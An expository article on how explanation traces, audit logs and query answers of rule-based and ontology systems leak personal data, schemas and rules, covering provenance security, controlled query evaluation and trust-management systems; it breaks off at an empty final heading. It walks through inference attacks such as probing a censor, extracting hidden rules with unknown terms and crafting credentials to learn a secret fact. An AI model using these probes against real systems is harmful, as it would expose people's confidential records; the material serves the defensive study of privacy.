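# How explanations and audit logs of rule-based AI systems leak personal data, schemas and rules

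## What a rule-based system reveals when it explains an answer

A rule-based system is a program that reaches answers by applying if-then statements to stored information. Researchers have built such programs to advise physicians on infections and to screen loan applicants. Because every step is an explicit statement, the program can print the steps that led to an answer. These steps help a physician decide whether to trust a recommendation and help a programmer find a faulty rule. They also contain stored information that the answer does not, which the reader may have no right to see.

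The knowledge base consists of facts and rules. A fact is a statement about a particular person or thing, such as "Ann takes methotrexate". A rule is a general if-then statement from which the program derives new facts. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people may rely on the output of an AI system, describes the reasoning as a closure, in which the program starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose premises are all present, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The schema is the vocabulary and structure of the knowledge base, meaning the kinds of things and relations it can record. A clinic's schema can include a relation "takes" between persons and drugs before anyone has entered any patients.

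### A clinic with three rules

Suppose a clinic uses the following knowledge base, which simplifies medical practice. A live vaccine contains a weakened but living germ, and the drug methotrexate suppresses the immune system.

- R1: If a person is pregnant, that person gets no live vaccine.
- R2: If a person is immunosuppressed, that person gets no live vaccine.
- R3: If a person takes an immunosuppressant drug, that person is immunosuppressed.
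- F1: Ann takes methotrexate.
- F2: Methotrexate is an immunosuppressant drug.

A receptionist who is booking appointments asks whether Ann may have a live vaccine. The program answers "refused". If it also prints its explanation trace, the record of the facts and rules behind this one answer, the receptionist sees this:

```
Ann gets no live vaccine
  by R2: if a person is immunosuppressed,
         that person gets no live vaccine
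  from:  Ann is immunosuppressed
    by R3: if a person takes an immunosuppressant drug,
           that person is immunosuppressed
    from:  Ann takes methotrexate                      (F1)
           methotrexate is an immunosuppressant drug   (F2)
```

The answer alone is consistent with either pregnancy or a weakened immune system, so the receptionist cannot tell which applies. The trace shows which one it is and includes the drug's name.

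A knowledge base entails a statement when the statement must be true if everything in the knowledge base is true or, as *Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* (2019) puts it, when every model of the knowledge base satisfies the statement. The clinic's knowledge base entails that Ann gets no live vaccine, but it does not entail that Ben, a patient with an empty record, may have one. The program answers "allowed" for Ben only because, by convention, it allows whatever it cannot derive a reason to refuse. This convention lets a reader draw conclusions from what the record lacks.

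A justification is a minimal set of facts and rules that entails the answer. Ann's refusal has only one, which consists of F1, F2, R2 and R3. Without any one of the four, the refusal no longer follows. If Ann were also pregnant, that fact and R1 would form a second justification. Provenance is the record of which input data produced a result and how the program combined them. According to *Datalog with First-Class Facts* (2024), the coarsest and most popular form in rule systems is lineage, which lists the input facts that contributed to each derived fact. The lineage of Ann's refusal is F1 and F2, so it leaves out the rules but still reveals the methotrexate.

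An audit log is a record of many decisions, kept for later inspection. For each request, the clinic's log might hold the time, the receptionist's name, the patient, the answer and the full trace.

Whether a sensitive record exists at all depends partly on the choices of the engine's designers. Some engines for Datalog, a widely used rule language, can trace any derived fact back through the rules to the initial facts. *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming* (2026) names Soufflé and Nemo as examples. Other engines keep no such trace. *Does SRL Pave the Road to Explainable Reasoning?* (2026) compares two engines and finds that one of them, Comunica, runs each rule as a separate query and emits a flat stream of results with no derivation history. Adding the history would be feasible, but it would add work to every rule evaluation.

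### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

The trace explanation began as a debugging aid in MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infectious diseases. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the project's members, recounts that Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule as LISP code. The group noticed that showing the same rule in English would partly justify to a physician the question the program had just asked. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY, let users repeat it to move up the chain of reasoning towards the final goal, and added HOW to move down the other branches.

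*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) contains a sample session with MYCIN. The program displays a question about whether a patient's infection began in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program lists three facts already established about the organism (its reaction to a stain, its shape and its need for oxygen), then the one condition still open, then the conclusion that would follow, with the label RULE037. When the physician asks HOW it established the result of the stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the earlier question.

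These commands relied on a "history tree", which recorded each goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for it and why any of those rules had failed. The designers wanted to "make every part of the system's knowledge base and reasoning process accessible", which was sensible for their user. The physician had typed in the patient's details and was entitled to all of them, so an explanation could hardly leak them to the physician. The medical rules were there to be learned from. In the clinic above, the leak occurs because one person enters F1 and another reads the trace.

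In a later survey of 200 physicians, the MYCIN group found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. Switching the trace off therefore removes a feature that users want.

Traces have changed little in form since then. In *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025) print one for a refused loan. It contains the applicant's monthly debt ($2,000) and income ($5,000), the ratio the program computed from them (0.4), the internal names of these properties, and the complete rule, which refuses anyone whose ratio exceeds 0.349999. They intend such traces mainly for the engineers who maintain the rules, though they expect end users to benefit too. They also offer a contrastive explanation, which compares a refused applicant with an accepted one. Their example includes the accepted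 applicant's monthly debt of $1,000 and credit score of 700, which are the figures of Charlie, another of their three invented applicants. A lender who sent that explanation to the refused applicant would also disclose another customer's finances.

### Three kinds of secret, three kinds of reader

Ann's trace reveals facts, schema and rules, and the harm differs for each. The fact concerns one person, and because physicians prescribe methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and some cancers, the drug's name also hints at a diagnosis. The trace's wording reveals the schema, showing that the clinic stores medication by patient and classes drugs by their effect on the immune system, which is what someone would need to know to query the database further. The trace also prints rules R2 and R3 in full, and their numbers suggest an R1 that it did not print.

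How much a leaked rule matters depends on the field. Medical guidance on live vaccines is public, so the clinic loses nothing when a receptionist reads R2. The lender's limit is more sensitive, because an applicant who learns it knows how much debt to pay off, or conceal, before applying again. *Hiding Data and Structure in Workflow Provenance* (Bao and Roy, 2011) makes a similar distinction for workflows, which are chains of data-processing steps, by treating the privacy of the data, of what each step computes and of the overall structure as separate concerns.

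Readers also differ in how they question the system. A receptionist who asks one question learns what the reply contains and implies, while a reader who probes sends a series of chosen requests and compares the responses. Even with traces switched off, a receptionist who asks about Ann in January and again the next January, and gets "refused" both times, has good reason to discount pregnancy. Designers of explanation tools have begun to plan for readers who probe. In *AWARE-RG*, Bashir, Podder and colleagues (2026) assume an authorised but malicious analyst who compares explanations across queries to learn more than the analyst's role permits.

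An auditor or database administrator with access to the log can read Ann's trace alongside everyone else's, even if they never asked about her. A trace that is harmless when Ann's own doctor sees it may be a serious breach when someone else reads it in the log, so what a record reveals depends on who reads it.

### Disclosure and obfuscation

A designer who cared only about secrecy could withhold all provenance, but two incidents described in *A Core Calculus for Provenance* (Acar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2013) show why secrecy cannot be the only aim. In 2003, a Word document about British intelligence before the invasion of Iraq became public with too much provenance: its change history still contained the names of supposedly secret contributors. In 2008, a story about the near-bankruptcy of United Airlines in 2002 appeared on the main page of Google News with too little provenance. It had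 no date, and investors who took it for current news drove down the share price.

To state both aims exactly, Cheney (2011), in *A Formal Framework for Provenance Security*, introduced the properties of disclosure and obfuscation, which Acar and colleagues restate and refine. Their opening example is a one-line program:

```
if x ≠ 1 then (y, y) else (z, w)
```

A recipient, Alice, may see z and w but neither x nor y, and only the value of x is confidential. Suppose z and w both happen to equal 42 and the program returns (42, 42). From the result alone Alice cannot tell whether x is 1. Perhaps x = 1 and the program returned z and w, in which case y could be anything; or perhaps x ≠ 1 and y is 42. (The 2013 text prints these two cases the wrong way round.)

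Now suppose the program attaches provenance to each number, such as a label for the place it came from. If the first branch had run, both 42s would carry the label of y. Instead, one carries the label of z and the other the label of w, so Alice knows that the second branch ran and that x = 1, which the output alone did not reveal. Chong's *Towards Semantics for Provenance Security* gives a simpler example, in which a program tests whether a secret number is odd or even and returns 0 either way. The output reveals nothing about the number, but the trace records which branch ran and therefore shows whether the number was even.

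In the general definitions, T is the set of all possible traces. P is the function that turns a trace into what the reader sees, which Cheney calls a provenance view. The reader may see the whole trace, a shortened one or only the answer. Q is a property of the trace, equal to 1 if the trace has the property and 0 if it doesn't.

- **Disclosure.** P discloses Q if, for every t and every t′ in T, P(t) = P(t′) implies Q(t) = Q(t′).
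- **Obfuscation.** P obfuscates Q if, for every t in T, there exists a t′ in T such that P(t) = P(t′) and Q(t) ≠ Q(t′).

A view discloses Q if traces that look the same to the reader never differ on Q, so the reader can always determine Q from the view. It obfuscates Q if the reader can never do this, because every trace looks the same as another that differs on Q. A view that lets the reader determine Q for some traces but not others does neither.

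The clinic's bare answer is such a view. Assume that the records are complete and that the receptionist knows the three rules but nothing else about the patient. To keep the set T small, let methotrexate be the only immunosuppressant in use, and let the program print every derivation it finds. There are then four possible cases.

| Patient's record | Answer | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor on methotrexate | allowed | no rule applies |
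| Pregnant only | refused | pregnancy, R1 |
| On methotrexate only | refused | F1, F2, R3, R2 |
| Both | refused | both derivations |

If Q is "the patient is pregnant" and P is the answer without the trace, disclosure fails because "refused" covers both pregnant and non-pregnant patients. Obfuscation also fails, because "allowed" arises in only one case, where the patient is not pregnant, and obfuscation would require another case with the same answer in which the patient is pregnant.

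Rewording the answer cannot fully obfuscate the condition that a working safety rule tests. For "allowed" to leave open whether the patient is pregnant, the program would have to allow a live vaccine for at least one pregnant patient. The only alternative is to refuse the vaccine to everyone.

Acar and colleagues therefore add weaker, one-sided versions of obfuscation. P *positively obfuscates* Q if, for every t with Q(t) = 1, there exists a t′ with Q(t′) = 0 and P(t) = P(t′). The reader can then never be sure that Q holds, but may sometimes be sure that it does not. *Negative obfuscation* swaps the 0 and the 1, and a view with both properties fully obfuscates Q.

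The clinic's bare answer passes the positive test. Every pregnant patient receives "refused", but so does a patient who is only on methotrexate, so the answer doesn't reveal a pregnancy. It doesn't reveal methotrexate use either, because a patient who is only pregnant gets the same answer. Acar and colleagues argue that the positive test is the right standard for sensitive data because revealing that the data are absent does no harm. That is usually true, but a woman who has lost a pregnancy her colleagues know about may not want "allowed" on the receptionist's screen. The clinic would need negative obfuscation to protect her, which it cannot have because "allowed" always reveals that a patient is not pregnant.

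When the view is the full trace, positive obfuscation of the drug fails because the line "Ann takes methotrexate" appears only when it is true. The program prints every derivation, so the trace fully discloses both conditions.

Suppose a program always tries R1 first and stops at the first derivation it finds. If a patient is both pregnant and on methotrexate, the trace mentions only pregnancy, so a reader cannot tell whether she takes the drug. One-sided definitions of disclosure cover such cases. P *positively discloses* Q through a test q on the view if, for every t, q(P(t)) = 1 implies Q(t) = 1. It *negatively discloses* Q through q if, for every t, q(P(t)) = 0 implies Q(t) = 0. If q tests whether the trace mentions methotrexate, the first-derivation trace positively discloses the drug, because a mention proves that the patient takes it. It does not negatively disclose the drug, because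 the trace can omit it even when the patient takes it. The definition has to name the test, since otherwise a test that always returns 0 would satisfy the positive version while revealing nothing.

The same arrangement protects information about pregnancy less well. Ann's trace ends in R2 and doesn't contain the word "pregnant", but a receptionist who knows that the program tries R1 first can infer that R1 failed and that Ann is not pregnant. In all four cases, this view reveals whether the person is pregnant. A record like MYCIN's history tree, which notes failed rules and why they failed, would show explicitly that R1 failed because Ann is not pregnant.

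Chong shows that removing the sensitive lines from a trace may not be enough to hide what they contain. One of Chong's programs reads a public value and, depending on it, combines a second input with either a third or a fourth. The observer must not learn whether the third or the fourth affects the result. But if the trace omits both names and still records which branch ran, an observer who knows the program can tell which one did. In the clinic, a receptionist who sees a trace with F1 and F2 removed but R3 kept can likewise infer that Ann takes an immunosuppressant. Chong deliberately assumes that the observer knows the program, and considers the opposite assumption potentially dangerous. Chong's assumption is also realistic for rules that follow public medical guidance. Algorithms that redact a trace therefore have to account for what can be inferred from the remaining lines.

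A view that meets the definition of obfuscation may still protect very little, because the definition requires only one alternative that fits the view, however implausible. Cheney and Perera raise this objection in *An Analytical Survey of Provenance Sanitization*, using the example of a large greyscale image. A viewer may be unable to tell which of a million candidates is the true picture, but if the candidates differ by only one pixel each, the viewer still knows well enough what it shows.

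The same is true of the clinic. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients are pregnant, 10 others take methotrexate, and no patient is in both groups. The answer "refused" then raises the chance that a given patient takes the drug from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4. Positive obfuscation still holds here, but it fails when the reader knows more about the patient than the definition allowed for. If the receptionist asks about Bob, who cannot be pregnant, two of the four cases drop out of T, and the receptionist learns from "refused" that he takes methotrexate.

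## Ontologies that refuse to answer questions about secrets

In computer science, an ontology is a knowledge base written in a description logic, a type of formal language for describing classes of things and the relations between them. Its rules are called general axioms. A program called a reasoner answers questions from everything the ontology entails. It will therefore confirm that Ann, who takes methotrexate, is immunosuppressed, although nobody at the clinic entered that fact. To keep that fact secret, a designer has to control what users can infer as well as what they can look up.

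Controlled query evaluation protects secrets by placing a censor between the reasoner and the user. A clinic, for example, writes a policy listing the statements that a receptionist must never be able to infer. For each question, the reasoner finds the true answer, and the censor passes it on, withholds it or changes it. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) defines the method as rejecting some queries or adjusting the responses.

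### Refusing and lying

Suppose the policy hides the fact that someone is immunosuppressed, and the censor refuses a question only when the true answer would reveal this. The receptionist asks whether Ann is immunosuppressed and gets a refusal. The same question about Ben gets a "no". Anyone who sees the refusal and knows how the censor works can infer that Ann is immunosuppressed, because the censor refuses this question only when the true answer is "yes".

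The fix is to refuse the question about Ben too. A safe censor considers both possible answers and refuses if either would reveal a secret, even if the true answer would not. In their study of refusal, Biskup and Weibert assume that the user knows both the policy and the censor's algorithm. If the secret is that a person has AIDS, it must always seem possible to that user that the person does not have it.

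If the system lies instead of refusing, Ann and Ben both get "no", so a refusal no longer gives the secret away. Lying fails when the user knows that one of two denied secrets must be true. Suppose the clinic protects pregnancy as well as immunosuppression, and the receptionist already knows that the program refused Ann the vaccine, so Ann must have one of the two conditions. A receptionist who asks about both and gets "no" each time can tell that the system is lying.

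Biskup, Gogolin and colleagues (2009), in *Requirements and Protocols for Inference-Proof Interactions in Information Systems*, call this a "hopeless situation". Their lying censor avoids it by protecting the disjunction of all the secrets from the start, so the user never even learns that at least one of them is true. This would be dangerous at the clinic. A receptionist who knows the rules can infer the disjunction from "refused", so the censor would have to lie about the vaccine itself and reply "allowed".

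Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti compared the two methods in the early 2000s. A refusing censor never gives a false answer, but it also has to refuse harmless questions like the one about Ben. A lying censor shows no sign that it is protecting anything, but it has more to protect, and people may act on its false answers. A censor can also combine the methods, lying when only the true answer would do harm and refusing when both answers would. This combination can be more cooperative than either method alone.

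Whichever method it uses, the censor must keep a record of its earlier answers to each user. Biskup and colleagues keep a log of each user's assumed prior knowledge and all earlier replies. Their censor distorts an answer only when the truth would break the protection, so its replies depend on the order of the questions.

Changes to the data need the same care as questions. In one example, the database must always satisfy the constraint that Mr X has AIDS or cancer. A client asks the system to record that Mr X has AIDS, and the system confirms the change. The client can then infer that the entry was "false" before, and therefore that Mr X has cancer.

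### What counts as protected

Researchers disagree about what a censor must achieve. Under the simple confidentiality model, no secret may follow logically from what the user can see. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) uses this standard: a censor preserves confidentiality if the general axioms, together with all the queries the censor allows, entail no protected answer. The stricter standard, indistinguishability, requires a system with secrets to behave, for the user, exactly like some system without them.

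Bonatti and Sauro (2013), in *A Confidentiality Model for Ontologies*, show the gap between the two with an attack on a company's staff records.

1. The ontology lists every employee and the department in which each one works. There are n departments, and the last handles classified projects, so its membership is secret.
2. The censor removes every statement of the form "e works for department n" and publishes the rest. None of the removed statements follows from what remains, so the simple model is satisfied.
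3. The user knows that the company records exactly one department for each employee, and that the censor removes only what it must.
4. The user picks out the employees who seem to have no department. They are the members of department n.

The function from the full ontology to the published view is injective, meaning that no two ontologies the user considers possible produce the same view. The user can therefore invert the censor and recover the full ontology from the view. *A False Sense of Security* (Bonatti, 2023) reports that this is often true of methods built on the simple model.

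Bonatti and Sauro's own definition takes the user's knowledge into account. Let KB be the actual knowledge base and f the function that turns a knowledge base into the user's view. BK is the user's background knowledge about the subject, and PKB is the set of knowledge bases that the user considers possible. Then f is secure if, for every secret s, there exists a K in PKB such that

- f(K) = f(KB), and
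- K ∪ BK does not entail s.

This resembles positive obfuscation, but uses an alternative knowledge base instead of an alternative trace. The staff records fail because every alternative K in which someone has left department n produces a different view.

To build a secure view, Bonatti and Sauro's censor goes through the possible statements one at a time. It checks whether learning that a statement follows, or that it does not follow, would let the user infer a secret when combined with what the censor has already released. If either would, the censor leaves the statement out, whether or not it follows. The resulting view depends on the order in which the censor considers the statements. If the department assignments come first, the view omits the people in department n entirely, even from the list of employees. If the list of employees comes first, everyone stays on it, but the censor also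 has to hide who works in department n − 1 so that the user can't tell the two groups apart.

Other attacks use ordinary knowledge that the ontology lacks. Suppose the secret is that John is an oncology patient, and the view shows that "user123" is one. If John and user123 have the same social security number in the view, anyone who knows that such numbers are unique can identify John. *Reasoning about Disclosure in Data Integration in the Presence of Source Constraints* (Benedikt, Bourhis and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that publishes its buildings' opening hours, each patient's visiting hours, and a list of doctors with their buildings and specialties. If a patient's visiting hours match the opening hours of only one building, and every doctor there has the same specialty, a reader can infer what the patient is being treated for.

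Another attack extracts rules. Suppose a lender's censor hides the axiom that everyone with a high debt ratio is refused, but otherwise answers as much as it can. A user asks whether everyone with a high debt ratio who is also a "zzyx" is refused. That statement does not entail the hidden axiom, so a simple censor confirms it. But the ontology contains nothing about zzyxes, so the statement can be true only if the hidden axiom is true. Bonatti and Sauro note that rejecting unknown words would reveal the vocabulary instead, and that any known but unrelated word would work just as well for the attacker.

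The simple model is still sound when the user has no relevant background knowledge. Bonatti and Sauro prove that it is then a special case of their own model, one in which the user regards every subset of the knowledge base as possible. For example, a stranger who did not know that every employee has a department would learn nothing secret from the staff list. The simple model also doesn't require the designer to guess what attackers know, and it allows queries to be answered quickly in some widely used description logics.

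Bonatti objects that papers using the model don't state these assumptions. Their methods work only if the attacker doesn't know the censoring algorithm, or at least doesn't know the general axioms, and he considers this unrealistic. That seems right for medicine, where much of the terminology is public.

Efficiency is a weaker reason to choose the simple model than it may seem. Bonatti and Sauro can compute a secure view in polynomial time when the underlying logic is tractable and each rule in the user's knowledge has a single conclusion. The company can compute the view in advance, so queries run at normal speed. But a rule such as "every employee works for department 1, or 2, or 3..." has several alternative conclusions and belongs to a computationally harder class. Bonatti and Sauro suggest replacing such a rule with a stronger one that has a single conclusion. This is safe because it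 overestimates what the user knows, though the censor may have to hide more as a result.

### Policies that depend on consent

Early policies were lists of forbidden statements, which is a crude way to describe what a hospital wants. To hide who is in hospital, such a policy had to hide that there were any patients at all. Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies*, use rules about the user's knowledge instead. An epistemic dependency has the form

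∀x (K φ(x) → K ψ(x)),

where K means "the user knows that". For example, if the user knows that a patient has been admitted, the user must also know that the patient has signed a consent form. Where there is no consent form, the system cannot disclose the admission. If ψ is a contradiction, the user must never know φ.

A second paper from the same group, Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Exposure to Public Knowledge in Policy-Protected Description Logic Ontologies*, applies such rules to patients' genetic data. Variant v1 may indicate cystic fibrosis, and v2 affects muscle endurance. It is public knowledge that v1 is pathogenic and that pathogenic variants are sensitive. The policy has two rules:

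- The user may know that a patient has a variant only if the user also knows that the patient consented to sharing it.
- The user may never know that a patient has a sensitive variant.

Ann has v1, while Sam and Bob have v2. Ann and Sam consented, but Bob did not. The system can publish Sam's variant together with his consent. It cannot publish Bob's because there is no consent to publish with it. It cannot publish Ann's either, even though she consented, because the second rule has no exceptions.

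A *secure view* is a set of statements that the knowledge base entails and that, combined with what is already public, satisfies the policy. Sam's variant together with his consent is a secure view. A *leakage* occurs when the public knowledge violates the policy in a way that no further true statement could repair. If only Sam's variant had become public, it would break the first rule, but publishing his consent would repair the violation. If a security breach exposes Ann's variant, no true statement can repair the violation, so there is no longer a secure view.

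The protection in this example also depends on the stated background knowledge. Neither rule prevents the system from publishing that Ann consented to sharing v1. A reader who assumes that people consent only for variants they have would then infer her secret. The designer can prevent this by adding that assumption to the public knowledge. Ann's consent would then imply that she has v1, so no secure view could include the consent.

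Cima and colleagues also determine how the amount of computation grows with the number of stored facts. The results below are for DL-Lite_R, a description logic designed for large data sets.

| Policy | Detecting a leakage | Deciding whether a secure view made of plain facts exists |
|---|---|---|
| Any | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Acyclic | in AC⁰ | NP-complete |
| Full | polynomial time | polynomial time |
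| Acyclic and full | in AC⁰ | in AC⁰ |

A problem in AC⁰ is very easy, and here an ordinary database query can solve it. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. A policy is acyclic if its rules and the ontology's axioms never lead from the conclusion of a policy rule back to its condition. It is full if no conclusion refers to an unnamed "someone" or "something".

The last column is harder because plain facts have to name specific things. In one example, a patient's record is public. One rule requires users who know of the record to know that it belongs to some research trial, and another forbids them to know which trial. The sentence "this record is in some trial" satisfies both rules, but no list of plain facts can, because it would have to name the trial.

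### Choosing among several censors

A censor can often satisfy a policy in more than one way. *CQE under Epistemic Dependencies* (Marconi, Ricci and Rosati, 2025) gives the example of Lucy, who manages Tom and is in a relationship with him. Company policy protects the salaries of everyone except managers, and any relationship between a manager and their staff. The censor must hide Tom's salary. It must also hide either the relationship or the fact that Lucy manages Tom, with no reason to prefer one over the other. Marconi and colleagues therefore release only the facts that every optimal censor would release, where an optimal censor is one that could not release anything more without breaking the policy. This hides both the relationship and the fact that Lucy manages Tom, but still reveals that Lucy is a manager and earns $150,000.

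Another approach is to confirm any statement that follows under every optimal censor, taken separately. This gives more answers, but Cima and colleagues (2024) show that it can fail indistinguishability. One of their policies lets an advertiser learn a person's name or date of birth but never both. Some optimal censors release the name and others the date, so the system confirms neither. But if the advertiser asks whether the name is Ann *or* the date is a certain day, the system answers yes, because one half is true under every censor. A database that complied with the policy could not produce these three replies, because it would have to contain one of the two facts, and the system would then confirm that fact. The advertiser can therefore conclude that both are true. The printed proof mentions only the question with "or", but the argument needs all three. If the system instead reasons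 only from statements that all optimal censors release, it confirms none of the three and meets their definition.

Their definition is weaker than Bonatti and Sauro's, though. It requires only that some secret-free database give the same answers, even if the user would not find that database credible. The company's staff list would pass, since a database in which some employees have no department counts as an alternative. Bonatti warns specifically against this simplification, because an attacker who knows how the data are structured can still reconstruct hidden facts.

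Speed depends mainly on the policy. For arbitrary epistemic dependencies, answering questions under both approaches in the 2024 paper is coNP-complete in the number of facts, which is as intractable in practice as NP-complete. If the dependencies are acyclic, it is in AC⁰, because the system can rewrite each question into a database query that accounts for the policy. Marconi and colleagues built a rewriting tool of this kind for their own method and tested it in two scenarios on OWL2Bench, a standard benchmark, with the facts in an SQL database. Most of the rewritten queries ran in what they consider acceptable time.

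Marconi and colleagues had proved that, for certain classes of policy, including full ones, the method that hides both facts about Lucy and Tom always produces output that satisfies the policy. But *Tractable Query Answering under Epistemic Confidentiality Policies in DL Ontologies* (Marconi, Rieti and Rosati, 2026) reports that this method does not satisfy indistinguishability under epistemic dependencies. The paper proposes a new method, based on minimal violations of the policy, that satisfies indistinguishability and runs in polynomial time for DL-Lite_R. The new method never confirms anything that the earlier methods would have withheld, but it may withhold more. Marconi, Rieti and Rosati have implemented it and tested its feasibility on an existing benchmark.

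### Explanations under a censor

These censors all apply to answers. No published method seems to censor explanations together with answers, so the consequences for the clinic have to be derived from the definitions.

In the favourable case, Ann is pregnant, which the receptionist is allowed to know, and also takes methotrexate, which the receptionist is not allowed to know. Her refusal then has two justifications. Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, describes a simple way to find one by going through the knowledge base and deleting each statement if the remaining ones still entail the answer. The statements left at the end form a justification, and the order of deletion determines which one. If the program tries the protected statements first, it deletes "Ann takes methotrexate", because the refusal still follows from her pregnancy. This leaves "Ann is pregnant" and rule R1, which the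 program can safely print.

This needs only one entailment test per statement. Listing every justification and discarding the harmful ones could take far longer, since Peñaloza shows that one answer can have exponentially many justifications. The designer must still mark the right statements as protected. "Ann is immunosuppressed" is not stored anywhere, so marking only that sentence would not change what is deleted. The sentence would, however, appear in a full proof as an intermediate conclusion. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, a 2022 paper on explanation tools, describes a proof as a structure that leads from stored axioms through intermediate conclusions to the answer.

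If Ann is not pregnant, her only justification involves methotrexate, so the program prints "refused" without an explanation. Pregnant patients do get an explanation, so the receptionist can infer from its absence that Ann takes an immunosuppressant, which the answer alone would not have revealed. The naive censor made the same mistake with its refusals.

The clinic's problem is hard to avoid. With Bonatti and Sauro's censor, the clinic can either tell the receptionist whether each patient may have a live vaccine or explain some of the refusals, but not both. If the receptionist knows that every refusal is due to pregnancy or immunosuppression, and only immunosuppression is secret, the result depends on what the censor reveals first. If it first reveals that a patient cannot have the vaccine, it must then withhold whether that patient is pregnant, because "not pregnant" would prove immunosuppression.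 It must do this even for pregnant patients, so it cannot give the harmless explanation either. If it reveals pregnancies first, it can explain why pregnant patients are refused, but it must withhold the answer about the vaccine for everyone else, so the receptionist could no longer book an appointment for a healthy patient.

The clinic could compromise by withholding the explanation from some pregnant patients at random. The earlier example had 30 pregnant patients and 10 others on methotrexate. If the program withholds the explanation from a fraction p of the pregnant patients, a patient refused without explanation has a 10 / (10 + 30p) chance of taking methotrexate. With p = 0, the receptionist is certain that the patient takes it. With p = ½, the chance is 40 percent. With p = 1, nobody gets an explanation and the chance is 25 percent, the same as for the bare answer.

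Printing a false explanation would be worse, because it would wrongly describe Ann as pregnant, and for Bob it would be absurd. The safest option is to give every refused patient the same fixed sentence, such as "a condition on file rules out live vaccines; ask the doctor". This sentence adds no information to the answer, so it cannot leak anything more, and a doctor with wider access can still see the real justification.

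### Hiding the vocabulary

An owner who wants to share an ontology but keep certain classes and relations in its schema secret can publish an interpolant. *Reasoning over Ontologies with Hidden Content*, a 2014 study of how to reuse partly hidden ontologies, defines an interpolant as an ontology that contains none of the hidden terms but has exactly the same consequences in the remaining terms. If the clinic hides "immunosuppressed" and "immunosuppressant drug", a single rule that whoever takes methotrexate gets no live vaccine replaces rules R2 and R3 and fact F2. This removes the classification of drugs but leaves Ann's prescription, because an interpolant preserves every fact that uses only visible terms.

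Interpolants can be very large. Suppose a rule has 20 conditions, each a hidden category with two visible members. The original needs 41 statements, one for the rule and 40 for the memberships. If the language doesn't allow "or" in conditions, an owner who leaves out the categories has to write a separate rule for every combination of members, which makes 2²⁰, or more than a million, rules.

Some ontologies have no finite interpolant. For example, if every employee belongs to a hidden class, and every member of that class reports to another member, the visible consequences are that each employee reports to someone, who reports to someone, and so on without end. *Reasoning over Ontologies with Hidden Content* notes that an interpolant may exist only if the ontology language is relatively weak and the ontology meets certain syntactic conditions.

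Its alternative, import-by-query, leaves the hidden ontology with its owner, who answers questions about it through a limited interface called an oracle. The recipient's program combines the oracle's replies with the recipient's own ontology. This works only if the recipient's ontology uses the shared terms in restricted ways, and the restrictions depend on the languages involved and the questions the oracle accepts. The oracle protects only the hidden terms, so if the clinic shares the terms "takes", "methotrexate" and "live vaccine", and the oracle accepts questions about how they are related, a recipient can still discover the rule that connects them.

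## Access-control rules: what a refusal and its reason reveal

An access-control policy is a set of rules for who may open a file, enter a building or delete a database. The program that applies the policy grants a request if the rules and the stored facts entail that it is allowed, and otherwise refuses it. Such a program gives only two answers, whereas an ontology answers every kind of question. But many access-control systems also let requesters contribute their own rules, so they may have more to leak than the two answers suggest.

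Some access-control systems accept credentials, which are digitally signed statements, from requesters because no single organisation knows everything that bears on a decision. For example, a visiting doctor might bring a credential from the hospital that employs her, and the clinic's policy might trust the hospital on that point. In this approach, called trust management, the program evaluates each request against the service's policy combined with the credentials the requester submits, so the requester extends the knowledge base for the length of that request.

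### A parking permit and a secret agent

Becker's *Information Flow in Trust Management Systems* analyses an attack on SecPAL, a policy language in which every statement has a named issuer. Credentials can contain conditions, and issuers can delegate. If Alice declares that the service "can say" a certain fact, then any statement of that fact by the service also counts as Alice's. The example of the attack comes from Gurevich and Neeman's *DKAL*, which proposes a competing language.

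A service gives a parking permit to anyone who consents to its parking rules. Its policy also holds confidential facts about who is a secret agent, which Alice may not ask about. She requests a parking permit for herself and submits two credentials that she has written:

- a conditional consent, by which she agrees to the parking rules if Bob is a secret agent;
- a delegation, by which she accepts the service's word on whether Bob is a secret agent.

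If the policy does list Bob as an agent, the delegation turns this into a statement by Alice. That statement meets the condition in her consent, so the service issues the permit.

Gurevich and Neeman concluded that Alice learns from the permit that Bob is an agent. Becker points out that the permit doesn't quite prove this. The service might have let Alice park anyway, for example because it already had her consent on file. Or its policy might already have contained a statement by Alice that Bob is an agent, which would meet the condition without the service having said so.

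Alice can rule out both explanations by repeating the request with only the conditional consent. If either were right, she would get the permit again. If the service refuses, the earlier permit must have depended on the delegation, which could only have had an effect if the service itself states that Bob is an agent.

Another pair of requests can prove that Bob is not an agent. If the service refuses Alice when she submits both credentials, either Bob is not an agent or her consent would not have been enough to get a permit anyway. She then submits an unconditional consent. If the service now issues the permit, consent was enough, so Bob must not be an agent.

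The table shows all three requests, assuming that consent is sufficient and that nothing else in the policy helps Alice.

| Alice submits | Bob is an agent | Bob is not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional consent and delegation | permit | refusal |
| Conditional consent alone | refusal | refusal |
| Unconditional consent | permit | permit |

SecPAL lets a service publish the queries it will answer and block all others. This would not stop Alice, because she only ever asks whether she can park, and the service has to answer that.

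In another of Becker's examples, an attacker who can see none of the policy learns the status of three hidden facts from two refusals and one success. Each probe adds something to the policy and asks whether a statement "ok" holds. The answer is no when the attacker adds the fact a, and no again when the attacker adds the fact b instead. The answer is yes when the attacker adds two rules, "a if c" and "b if a". These rules can contribute only a and b, so "ok" must hold when both are present. If the policy had already contained one of them, adding the other would have made "ok" true. The policy therefore contained neither, and the rules can have had an effect only if c is true.

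### Non-interference and opacity

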